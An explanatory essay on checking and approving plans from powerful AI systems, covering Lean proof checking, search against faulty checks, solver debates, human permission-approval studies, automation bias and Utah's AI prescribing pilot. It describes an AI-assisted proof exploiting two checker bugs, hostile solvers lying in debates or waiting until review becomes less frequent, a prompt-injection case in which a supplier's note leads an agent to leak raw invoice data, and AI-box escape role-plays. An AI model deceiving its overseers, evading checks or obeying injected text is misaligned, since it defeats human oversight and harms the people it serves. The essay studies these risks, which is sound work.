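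Xena gives an example of how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, and someone might write it in Lean as

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a well-formed statement, but no sound checker will accept a proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a statement that is accidentally too weak may have a valid proof.

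A Lean expert can spot the missing condition about zero in seconds, but other statements rest on long chains of definitions. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library just to state. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its formal statement depends on definitions contained in about 5,600 lines, and Xena's blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all.

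The blogger considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This makes sense, since most mistakes in the definitions would make such a theorem false and therefore unprovable. But if one entry on the list were defined too broadly, the theorem would be easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that mistake.

In around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that Xena counts as having Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but somebody who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that it did.

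Claude's software proofs have the same gap. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the project automatically converted existing tests into formal statements. The tests were built to make programs crash, so the statements are about crashing. An image library could satisfy them even if it turned every photograph upside down. In some cases Claude proved more, for example that the data compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard.

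People who use these methods keep running into this limit. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research results translated into Lean, warns that humans still need to check whether the formal statements match the papers. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, specification becomes the bottleneck, including the choice of model and assumptions. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed dozens of times. A full cryptographic protocol could require them to audit a thousand lines, though this was still significantly easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

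For the water authority, write φ for the formal specification of a good plan. It might require that the cost stays below 250 million dollars, that no outage exceeds four hours, and that a computer model of the network predicts less than 5 micrograms of lead per litre at 95 per cent of taps. A checked proof can establish

φ(x)

but the gatekeeper wants to know that

W(x) ∈ G

Going from the first to the second requires that anything satisfying φ will turn out acceptably in the real city, which no kernel can check. The computer model may be wrong about old pipe joints, and φ doesn't cover the river unless someone wrote it in.

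### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the problem to a missing check. Part of certain complicated definitions could disappear before the kernel inspected it. An invalid expression in that part let someone prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including a false one about Collatz. Developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a small demonstration of the bug.

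More worryingly, the false proof also passed nanoda, a second, independently written checker. The version used was a week old and had a different bug, which has since been fixed. The proof exploited both bugs by using an expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

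Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) was sceptical of second checkers. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and compared using one to towing a spare car everywhere. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher using a cybersecurity AI had found more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Although these mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs, they are good evidence that a second checker can be worth having.

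Lean's developers then applied the method to the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, the checker used on the Riemann proof. Claude wrote it under Breitner's supervision and proved that it will never accept a contradiction. That guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and a bug in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still undermine it. Breitner therefore had AI translate the checker into the programming language Rust, and used a separate tool to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now have to get past two checkers built with different tools.

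Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The risk is small today for anyone who uses several current checkers. Lean's kernel can become this reliable because its rules are few and completely known. An authority could not verify its knowledge of water treatment in the same way, because that knowledge is about a city that nobody has fully described.

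### Designs that a laboratory can test

Experiments can check an answer even when people have only a rough idea of why it should work. For example, the authority can coat a length of old pipe to see whether a new lining sticks to the inside, even though nobody can prove from axioms that it will.

Protein design is a good example. AI models can design proteins meant to bind to chosen target molecules, as many drugs do, and a laboratory can test whether each one binds. Suppose only 11 per cent of a model's designs pass the test.

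An error rate of 89 per cent is tolerable here because each failure uses up only one test, but it would be intolerable in a plan for a city's water. The chemists can test a batch of designs without predicting which ones will bind. If the designs succeed or fail independently, a batch of twenty will contain at least one that binds about 90 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90.

However, a binding test shows only whether the protein attaches to its target. The protein might also attach to something else in the body or provoke an immune reaction. Somebody has to think of each possibility and test for it separately. A solver with harmful goals could design a protein that did exactly what was requested but also caused harm.

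Some claims in a plan also take too long to test directly. If the plan uses a pipe lining that is supposed to last fifty years, a laboratory can heat the lining to age it faster, but converting weeks in an oven into decades underground requires a theory of how the material decays. If the solver invented the material, the only such theory people have may be the one the solver supplied.

### When no trial settles the matter

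A city-wide programme is harder to test than a lining. Trying it on 900 homes would reveal common problems, but it could easily miss rare ones. Imagine that none of the 900 homes suffers a particular harm in the first year. If the true rate is r, and homes are affected independently, the chance of seeing no cases is

(1 − r)⁹⁰⁰

This is still 5 per cent when r is about 1 in 300, so the usual statistical standard does not rule out a rate that high. At that rate, about 133 of 40,000 homes would be affected.

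Some harms appear only when the programme is large. The phosphate from 900 homes may be too little to change the river, while the phosphate from the whole city may be enough to feed algae. Measurements taken during the trial could therefore show no harm only because the trial is small. The authority could model how the river responds to larger amounts, but it would then be relying on the model instead of the trial.

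Other effects arrive too late to guide the decision. If low levels of some new chemical impaired children's learning, their schools might not notice for years, and by then crews would have finished the work. Stopping after a bad result also helps only if people can undo what they have done, and even if the authority stops adding phosphate next week, it cannot take back water that people have already drunk.

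A gatekeeper can reduce these problems by asking for a plan that is easier to check. Such a plan might start with reversible steps, spread the work over separate districts and leave some districts unchanged for comparison. These measures produce better evidence, but they also slow the programme down while people go on drinking lead-contaminated water. In a fast epidemic, the delay might do more harm than most of the errors these checks would catch.

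### Can a powerful plan be checkable?

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot safely use a superintelligence by checking its most important outputs first. The claim concerns what Yudkowsky calls pivotal outputs, which would be powerful enough to stop anybody from destroying the world with AI. According to the essay, no such output is also one that humans can check. The argument goes roughly as follows:

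1. If people cannot already devise the plan themselves, it must rely on something they do not know. At the least, they did not know that these actions would lead to this result.
2. People who lack that knowledge cannot work out everything the actions will do.
3. An AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than people in that domain.

People could not even guarantee this much, Yudkowsky adds, about a human as intelligent as themselves who was trying to fool them.

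The strongest reply is still Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano called the claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because it does not fit practical experience of research and development, where checking a result is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He had in mind AI contributions to alignment research, which could matter enormously without anyone having to carry out a mysterious plan.

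The reply is especially effective against line 2. People may not know a fact before they read the plan but be able to confirm it afterwards. If the solver's plan depends on an undiscovered leak under Mill Street, a crew can dig there to check. Some explanations might be beyond any human reader, but for many others the hard part is coming up with the idea. The mathematics of 2026 also supports Christiano, since people could check the provers' work in a subject where the provers were plainly not weaker than people.

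Checking a proof doesn't require predicting its effects, but Yudkowsky's argument is about effects in the world. Checking every fact the solver discloses will not reveal one it left out. For example, the crew may confirm the leak without learning that repairing it will push contaminated groundwater towards a neighbouring well. Asking the solver what else to look at can help if it is honest, but a dishonest solver might direct people only to facts that support its plan.

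Line 3 also sets too high a standard for most purposes. A gatekeeper only has to know that the outcome will stay inside the target set, not everything the plan will do, so Yudkowsky's claim is too strong for ordinary valuable work. Verified software or a better pipe lining can be worth billions without being pivotal, and people can check much of what matters about such work. But a plan meant to change the course of the world would have slow, widespread effects that are hard to reverse, and an incomplete check would leave much more room for disaster.

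### Searching for plans that pass a faulty check

A check that rarely fails on ordinary plans can fail much more often on the plans that a solver selects. Suppose one candidate plan in 100 does serious hidden harm, and an automatic check passes every harmless plan and one in 100 harmful ones. A randomly chosen plan that passes then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

The solver does not choose at random. It looks for the plan with the highest score among those that pass. A harmful plan may have an advantage here because, for example, it saves money by neglecting the river. In this illustration, the scores of harmless plans follow a bell curve, and the scores of harmful plans follow the same curve shifted upwards by two standard deviations. The chance that the winner is harmful then depends on how many plans the solver searches:

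| Plans searched | Chance that the winning plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |

A longer search finds plans with more extreme scores, and harmful plans are more common among these, so the risk rises even though the check is no worse and the solver does not aim to cause harm. If harmful plans scored three standard deviations higher on average, a search of a million plans would return a harmful one about 91 per cent of the time. If they had no scoring advantage, the chance would remain 1 in 10,000 however long the solver searched.

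A check's good record on human plans is weak evidence that it will be reliable on a superintelligence's plans. Human engineers try a few dozen ideas and rarely stumble on the flaws in their own review process. The false Collatz proof came from a more determined search, which exploited two separate bugs in checkers that experts had relied on for years.

The authority can keep a second test out of the search. If the solver never optimises against this test, and the test's errors are unrelated to those of the first check, the test should catch harmful plans at its normal rate. If it also misses one harmful plan in 100, the 22 per cent risk would fall to about 0.3 per cent. But if a plan fails and the authority reruns the solver until one passes, the second test gradually becomes part of the search. Officials therefore need to count how often they have used the test, and perhaps replace it after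 a few plans have failed.

### Asking for a program instead of a plan

In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, Barstad (2022) suggested asking an oracle for a "solution-generator" instead of a solution, to make the answers easier to check. A solution-generator is a small program that produces solutions to one kind of problem, and the oracle would have to make it narrow, modular and easy to verify. People could read the program's code, which should be much simpler than the oracle, and test it on problems with known answers.

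The water authority might ask for a program that predicts how lead levels change when crews replace a pipe or alter the water's chemistry. Its engineers could withhold ten years of measurements from the solver and compare them with the program's predictions. They could also test the program on other cities. Because the program is general, people could check thousands of its predictions instead of only the outcome of one city's plan.

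Asking for a general program also makes some kinds of cheating harder. If a solver's goal were to have crews dig up Mill Street, it could recommend this directly in a plan. To get the same result through the program, it would have to insert an error that affects Mill Street without spoiling the predictions elsewhere. A special rule for one street would look suspicious in a simulator that is supposed to work from general laws of chemistry and flow. Deception would still be possible, because the solver might spread the error over many innocent-looking lines.

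Barstad also proposes having one copy of the system write the program while another answers the original question directly, with neither knowing about the other's task. If the results differ, people could investigate. Programs that pass could help to verify more complicated ones, and over several rounds people might build up a set of tools they trust without ever trusting the system that wrote them. Barstad does not claim the plan is watertight, but thinks that following such methods faithfully could bring the total risk well below 50 per cent. That is a modest goal for a technology that might kill everyone, though the methods could be useful as a contingency plan.

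A commenter on the essay objected that a superintelligence may see a flaw in the checking program that people cannot see, so each check gives only a probability of safety. Stacking many checks could help if they fail for different reasons. The commenter also objected that finding the right specification is one of the hardest parts of formal verification, and that delegating this to an unfriendly AI seems especially unwise.

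The specification is easiest to write for narrow tasks. "Predict the lead concentration at this tap" is fairly clear, and a measurement shows whether the prediction was right, but there is no comparable test for "Write a good programme for the city". The authority's engineers would still have to devise the programme, using the simulator to compare options. If they let another program search through millions of options, it may select one that scores well only because of an error in the simulator. A simulator tested on past records is most likely to be wrong about treatments that no city has tried.

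### Letting solvers debate

People might also use one solver to expose flaws in another's plan. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, credits this idea to a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Sornwanee worked out what superintelligent debaters would do in a simple mathematical model where a question has two possible answers and every solver knows the correct one, but the person asking doesn't.

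The solvers answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. If they all agree, the person has to accept their answer. Otherwise there is a debate of T rounds, in which every solver presents one piece of evidence per round for the answer it gave. The person then accepts the better-supported answer and picks one of its supporters at random. Each solver tries to maximise

U = I + ε·C

where I is 1 if the person picks that solver and 0 if not, and C is 1 if the person ends up with the correct answer and 0 if not. A positive ε means that the solvers slightly prefer people to be right, and a negative one means that they slightly prefer people to be wrong.

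Each piece of evidence for the false answer adds 1 to that answer's score in the person's mind, and each piece for the true answer adds 1 + λ. If λ is positive, the truth is a little easier to argue for. The person systematically errs by treating each piece of evidence a debater selected as if it had turned up by itself.

With a single solver, the person can reject the correct answer simply because it is surprising. If they initially give that answer a 5 per cent chance, one piece of evidence with λ = 0.1 raises it to only about 14 per cent. A solver whose main goal is to be picked would do better to endorse the popular answer.

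Two solvers can improve on this even if both are mildly hostile. Let ε be −0.05 and λ be 0.1. After a long enough debate, an even split goes to the truth because its evidence is slightly stronger. The reasoning runs backwards from the second solver:

- If the first solver tells the truth, the second gets 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 by agreeing. Lying would lose the debate and give it −0.05, so it agrees.
- If the first solver lies, the second gets 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 by telling the truth and winning. Joining the lie would give it only 0.5, so it tells the truth.
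- The first solver foresees both cases. Lying would give it −0.05 and telling the truth gives it 0.45, so it tells the truth.

Adding a third solver reverses the result. There can no longer be a tie, and the larger group always wins. If the first two solvers disagree, the third gets 0.45 by siding with the truth and 0.5 by siding with the lie, so it lies. Because the third would side with the lie, the second solver lies even if the first told the truth. The first then cannot win by telling the truth, so all three lie.

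Sornwanee proves that this pattern continues. When the truth is slightly easier to argue for and the solvers are slightly hostile, an even number of solvers all tell the truth and an odd number all lie. When the truth is slightly harder to argue for and the solvers are slightly friendly, an even number all lie and an odd number all tell the truth. The outcome depends on which answer is easier to support when the number of solvers is even, because that decides ties, and on the solvers' slight preference about whether people are right when the number is odd.

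An authority that knew either of these facts could choose the number of solvers accordingly. If it knew neither, it could put the same question to a pair and to a separate group of three. The model implies that the two groups would disagree whenever ε and λ had opposite signs, so the authority would at least have a warning. They would agree on the truth if both were positive and on the lie if both were negative, so agreement alone would not show that the answer was true. The groups would also have to be unaware of each other, or their incentives would change.

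In all these cases the solvers within a group agree, so no debate takes place. They respond to what would happen if there were one. The person asking sees the same unanimous answer whether the solvers tell the truth or lie, and gets no arguments to examine.

The theorems require both λ and ε to be small, and the debate to be long enough to overcome the person's initial opinion. If that opinion is 95 to 5 and λ is 0.1, the debate must last at least thirty rounds. The solvers must also care mostly about being picked, anticipate one another perfectly and make no secret agreements. A superintelligence might well anticipate the others, but the theorems still depend on whether training has made it care mostly about being picked, and debate was supposed to make its motives less important.

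Some questions about a plan, such as "Will this programme damage the river?", call for a yes or no, but a solver's best honest answer might be that the chance is 20 per cent. The authority could instead have the solvers debate smaller factual questions, such as whether a particular main leaks, and send a crew to look when they disagree. The solvers would then have something to lose by lying, however persuasive they were.

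## People deciding which steps to carry out

Checks and debates give the gatekeepers evidence about a plan, but people still have to decide which steps the crews carry out. How much their approval protects the city depends on the procedure, which could be anything from months of study by a panel to a signature from an official who hasn't read the plan.

### A procedure for approving a plan

The water authority might proceed like this:

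1. One engineer reads the whole plan and lists everything it assumes about the city.
2. Specialists read the steps in their own fields. The health regulator looks at the phosphate, the river agency at the drains and the operations manager at the road closures.
3. Readers put their questions in writing.
4. A panel approves the whole plan, rejects it or sends it back with new rules.
5. Crews carry out the first stage, and the panel looks at the results before it lets them start the next.

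Because the solver keeps no memory, each question requires a new run with the plan included in the data. Each answer is also another chance for the solver to influence its readers, so the authority should prefer questions whose answers somebody can check. For example, "Which mains does step 14 assume are empty?" is a better question than "Is step 14 safe?"

If the panel approves a plan in stages, it doesn't have to forecast as far ahead, but it has more difficulty seeing how the steps fit together. The procedure above therefore starts with the whole plan, which requires extra meetings.

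The panel should not simply strike out a step it dislikes. Cutting into an old lead pipe can release particles into the water, so a plan may have residents flush their taps afterwards. If the panel deleted the flushing to save water, the remaining steps would form a new plan that neither the solver nor the engineers had assessed.

Each stage should end at a point where the work can stop safely. Steps differ in how hard they are to undo. The authority can turn off a dosing pump in minutes and reopen a road in a day, but rebuilding a demolished reservoir might take years. It could schedule the steps that are hardest to undo as late as possible and require two signatures for them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, recommends that approval requests show whether people can recover from the action. The authority could include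 this information on its approval forms.

### Three harmless steps

Suppose a hospital's district can get its water from a north main, a south main or a well, and any one of them is enough. The plan includes these steps:

- Step 14: remove the north main, which has lead joints, and build its replacement the following year.
- Step 27: close the south main for six weeks while crews line it.
- Step 33: stop the well for a week to replace its pump.

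Carrying out any one of these steps leaves the hospital with two water sources, and carrying out any two leaves it with one. But if crews shut off the well during the six weeks when the south main is closed, the hospital has no water for a week.

A gatekeeper who compares step 33 with a map drawn before the programme began will see two other sources and approve the step. If different people approve the three steps, perhaps nobody will compare them. Checking every combination by hand is impractical, since sixty steps contain 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. At ten minutes each, the groups of three alone would take about 5,700 hours.

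An up-to-date map would show the problem before crews stopped the well, but by then refusing that step might also do harm. If the old pump is about to fail, the north main is gone and the south main is in pieces, the authority has no good option left. It could reach this position without ever approving a step that looked dangerous.

Software can prevent this by keeping a list of working sources and rejecting any step that would remove the last one. Like the program that tracks spending, it covers only what somebody has told it to track.

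AI agents that ask for permission create the same problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

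They had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
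| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the combined effect may also have helped, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The arrangement made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either display. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than an official who sees one unsafe request a year.

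Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. If two reviewers made mistakes independently, both would approve only about 6 per cent, but reviewers who read the same misleading document are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks where each file came from and blocks an action if it finds a violation or lacks evidence. With one agent, this reduced the runs with unauthorised effects from 52 of 120 to 6, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. They advise letting software settle what it can and bringing in people where it is uncertain. For example, if a program already enforces the authority's budget, the panel can spend more time considering the river.

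### What people approve

People also approve questionable actions that are in plain sight. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action individually let through 40.3 per cent of those.

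Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group let through 60.4 per cent. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. People reported feeling in control whichever method they used, so a gatekeeper's sense of control is poor evidence that the gate works.

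Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since an unrequested action is not a mistake if the person wants it. Among the people who decided on each action individually, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. It is harder to defend the 12 who let the assistant read private messages for a task that did not require it.

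In 2026, when Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for its coding tool Claude Code, it reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not show that users were careless. It also does not show how many harmful requests they stopped.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that program contains. Because the paper examined only reports of trouble, these counts do not measure how often approval works.

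*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. The authority's panel should be less fatigued, since sixty steps over five years is about one a month. But it will still be under pressure to deliver if the mayor has promised clean water by a certain date.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Some of the best measurements of this bias come from medicine, because researchers can compare doctors' decisions with known answers.

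*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so expertise gives only partial protection. The experimenters created the suggestions themselves and made them wrong more often than a hospital would probably tolerate, so these figures do not predict error rates in practice.

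Advice can improve decisions overall even if it is only right most of the time. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's, but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

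The AI's wrong answers were dangerous mainly when they seemed well supported. In cases where the AI was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 when none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to agree with the AI may have been more likely to see support. The result is still a concern for the authority, because a superintelligent solver could attach a convincing reference to every step.

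Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy was worse after AI assistance in only 0.6 per cent of observations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes in a real-world trial and found no sign that the physicians had simply copied the AI's assessments.

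The first two of these percentages include all the cases in which the AI was right. If an AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and reviewers accept everything it recommends, it can spoil at most 1 per cent of their decisions, even though they catch none of its errors. A low rate of spoiled decisions therefore shows that the AI and its reviewers do well together, but not that the reviewers would stop a bad plan.

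The authority needs to know what share of bad plans its gatekeepers stop. It could test them by slipping a few plans with known flaws in among the genuine ones. This would measure how well they catch flaws that the authority's own engineers can invent, but a superintelligence might write flawed plans that are much harder to recognise.

### Persuasion

The radiologists deferred to suggestions that came without arguments, but a solver could also argue for its plan. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz for money while either a language model or a person with a financial incentive to persuade them argued for a particular answer. The model was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether the answer was right or wrong.

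Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Further training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. Training a solver on readers' approval could likewise make it more persuasive and less accurate.

Deciding on a pipe programme differs from answering a quiz or forming a political opinion, because gatekeepers have months to decide, colleagues to consult and instruments that can settle some of the claims. They can also refuse to talk to the solver at all. Nobody knows how much these precautions would help against a system far more capable than the models in these experiments.

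Older discussions of this risk often cite the "AI-box" role-plays that Yudkowsky began in 2002. Yudkowsky played a confined AI and exchanged text messages for a couple of hours with a volunteer who played its gatekeeper. By Yudkowsky's account, three of the five volunteers agreed to let the AI out. These games are very weak evidence about what real gatekeepers would do, because there were only five, the players kept the conversations secret, and the volunteers chose to take part and knew that nothing dangerous would escape.

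### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

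Accounts of the details differ. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which relies on the company's description, reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage and a 10 per cent sample each month in the last. Physicians also review every case that involves a side effect. Before the pilot moves to its next stage, the AI must meet safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

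Only in the first stage must a physician approve the prescription before the patient can use it. From the second stage on, the patient may already be using the cream when a physician looks at the case. This is reasonable for acne, because a patient can usually stop using a cream without lasting harm. The range of possible mistakes is also small, because the AI is in effect an oracle limited to a fixed list of answers. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

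The first stage should detect an AI that is often wrong. If physicians would agree with only 90 per cent of its prescriptions in the long run, there is about a 6 per cent chance that they would agree with at least 95 of the first 100. Rare harms are much harder to detect, as in the trial on 900 homes. If none of the first 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be about 1 in 170. Random sampling can also miss rare errors. If ten prescriptions contain a serious error, a 10 per cent sample has about a 35 per cent chance of including none of them.

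Measuring how often an AI agrees with physicians cannot reveal errors that physicians would also make. Automation bias may also inflate the agreement rate if reviewers see the AI's choice before making their own. In Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, the state reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but when clinicians disagree with the AI no more often than with each other, a disagreement no longer shows who was wrong.

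An agreement target would be a bad test for a superintelligent solver, because the solver's most valuable plans would be ones the engineers would not have chosen. Reviewing less often after a run of good results also assumes that the solver will keep behaving as it has. A hostile solver might wait for reviews to become less frequent if its data revealed how closely people were watching, though there is no reason to suspect the acne AI of this.

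The earlier pilot also shows that such a schedule can be disputed. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the AI's decisions, across 192 drugs, in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter making that recommendation.

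Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use can quickly lead to far more AI in healthcare than anyone first intended. By then Utah had also approved an AI to renew some psychiatric drugs, and Nolla's new prescriptions followed in October. The state kept some limits on the experiment through the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts twelve months unless the parties extend it and forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical harm caused by the AI's outputs.

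### The pressure to let systems act

Human approval takes a lot of time when a system takes many actions. The people in Yan's study who approved all 18 actions spent about 8 seconds on each. If a team of agents took 10,000 actions in a day, approving them at that rate would take about 22 hours. At the 33 seconds per decision of Hossain and colleagues' best display, it would take about 92 hours, a full day's work for about a dozen people.

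Approval also accounts for a growing share of the total cost as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. Suppose one run of a solver costs $1 million and a careful human review costs $200,000. After six years at that rate, the run would cost about $250, while the cost of the review would be unchanged. Genewein and colleagues expect cognitive tasks that still require humans to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. More advanced systems may need far more computing, though, which would slow the fall in costs.

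Medical evidence does not clearly show that human approval improves decisions enough to justify the expense. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

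These trials measure average accuracy on ordinary cases. The authority's gate exists mainly to stop the rare plan that would do great harm, so it could make the typical plan slightly worse and still be worth keeping. But owners see the average results every month and may not see a disaster that the gate prevented for years.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that competition will tend to turn tools into agents. A system that acts on its own is worth more because it does not have to wait for a person. It can also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop. Anyone who keeps a tool will therefore fall behind rivals who use agents.

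An autonomous system working for the water authority could test a pipe in the morning and use the result by noon. The advisory solver would have to recommend the test, wait for approval and a crew, and then start again with the new data. Gwern's argument is strongest where speed matters and mistakes do little harm, as in much of software, and weaker for a water authority, which can tolerate some delay and has no competitors. Some of the choices Gwern describes, such as how long to calculate, affect only what happens inside the machine, so the advisory design can let the solver make them.

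### Requiring tools by law

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks governments can resist this pressure. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he writes that tools with only one or two of these properties could provide almost everything people want from AI. For example, medical researchers with powerful tools could speed up medicine without an AI that replaces them.

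Aguirre concedes that cures would arrive later and calls this a real drawback. He argues that waiting is still better, because people can build more autonomous systems once they know how to make them safe, but may not recover if they build them too early. Almost everyone would eventually receive the benefits, but people who die during the wait would not, so the argument depends on how long the wait is and how likely a disaster would be without it.

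Aguirre's legal proposals would change what competitors can gain by removing the gate. Governments would measure and cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Developers of systems that combine all three dangerous properties would face strict liability, paying for harm even if they had not been careless. Safe harbours would exempt developers of more limited and controllable systems. The most capable systems would also need safety guarantees before release. Aguirre considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

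A fixed cap would weaken over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so after five years a company could do under the cap what had once taken about 243 times as much computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap and would need other countries to do the same, but Aguirre acknowledges that companies and governments feel strong pressure to race.

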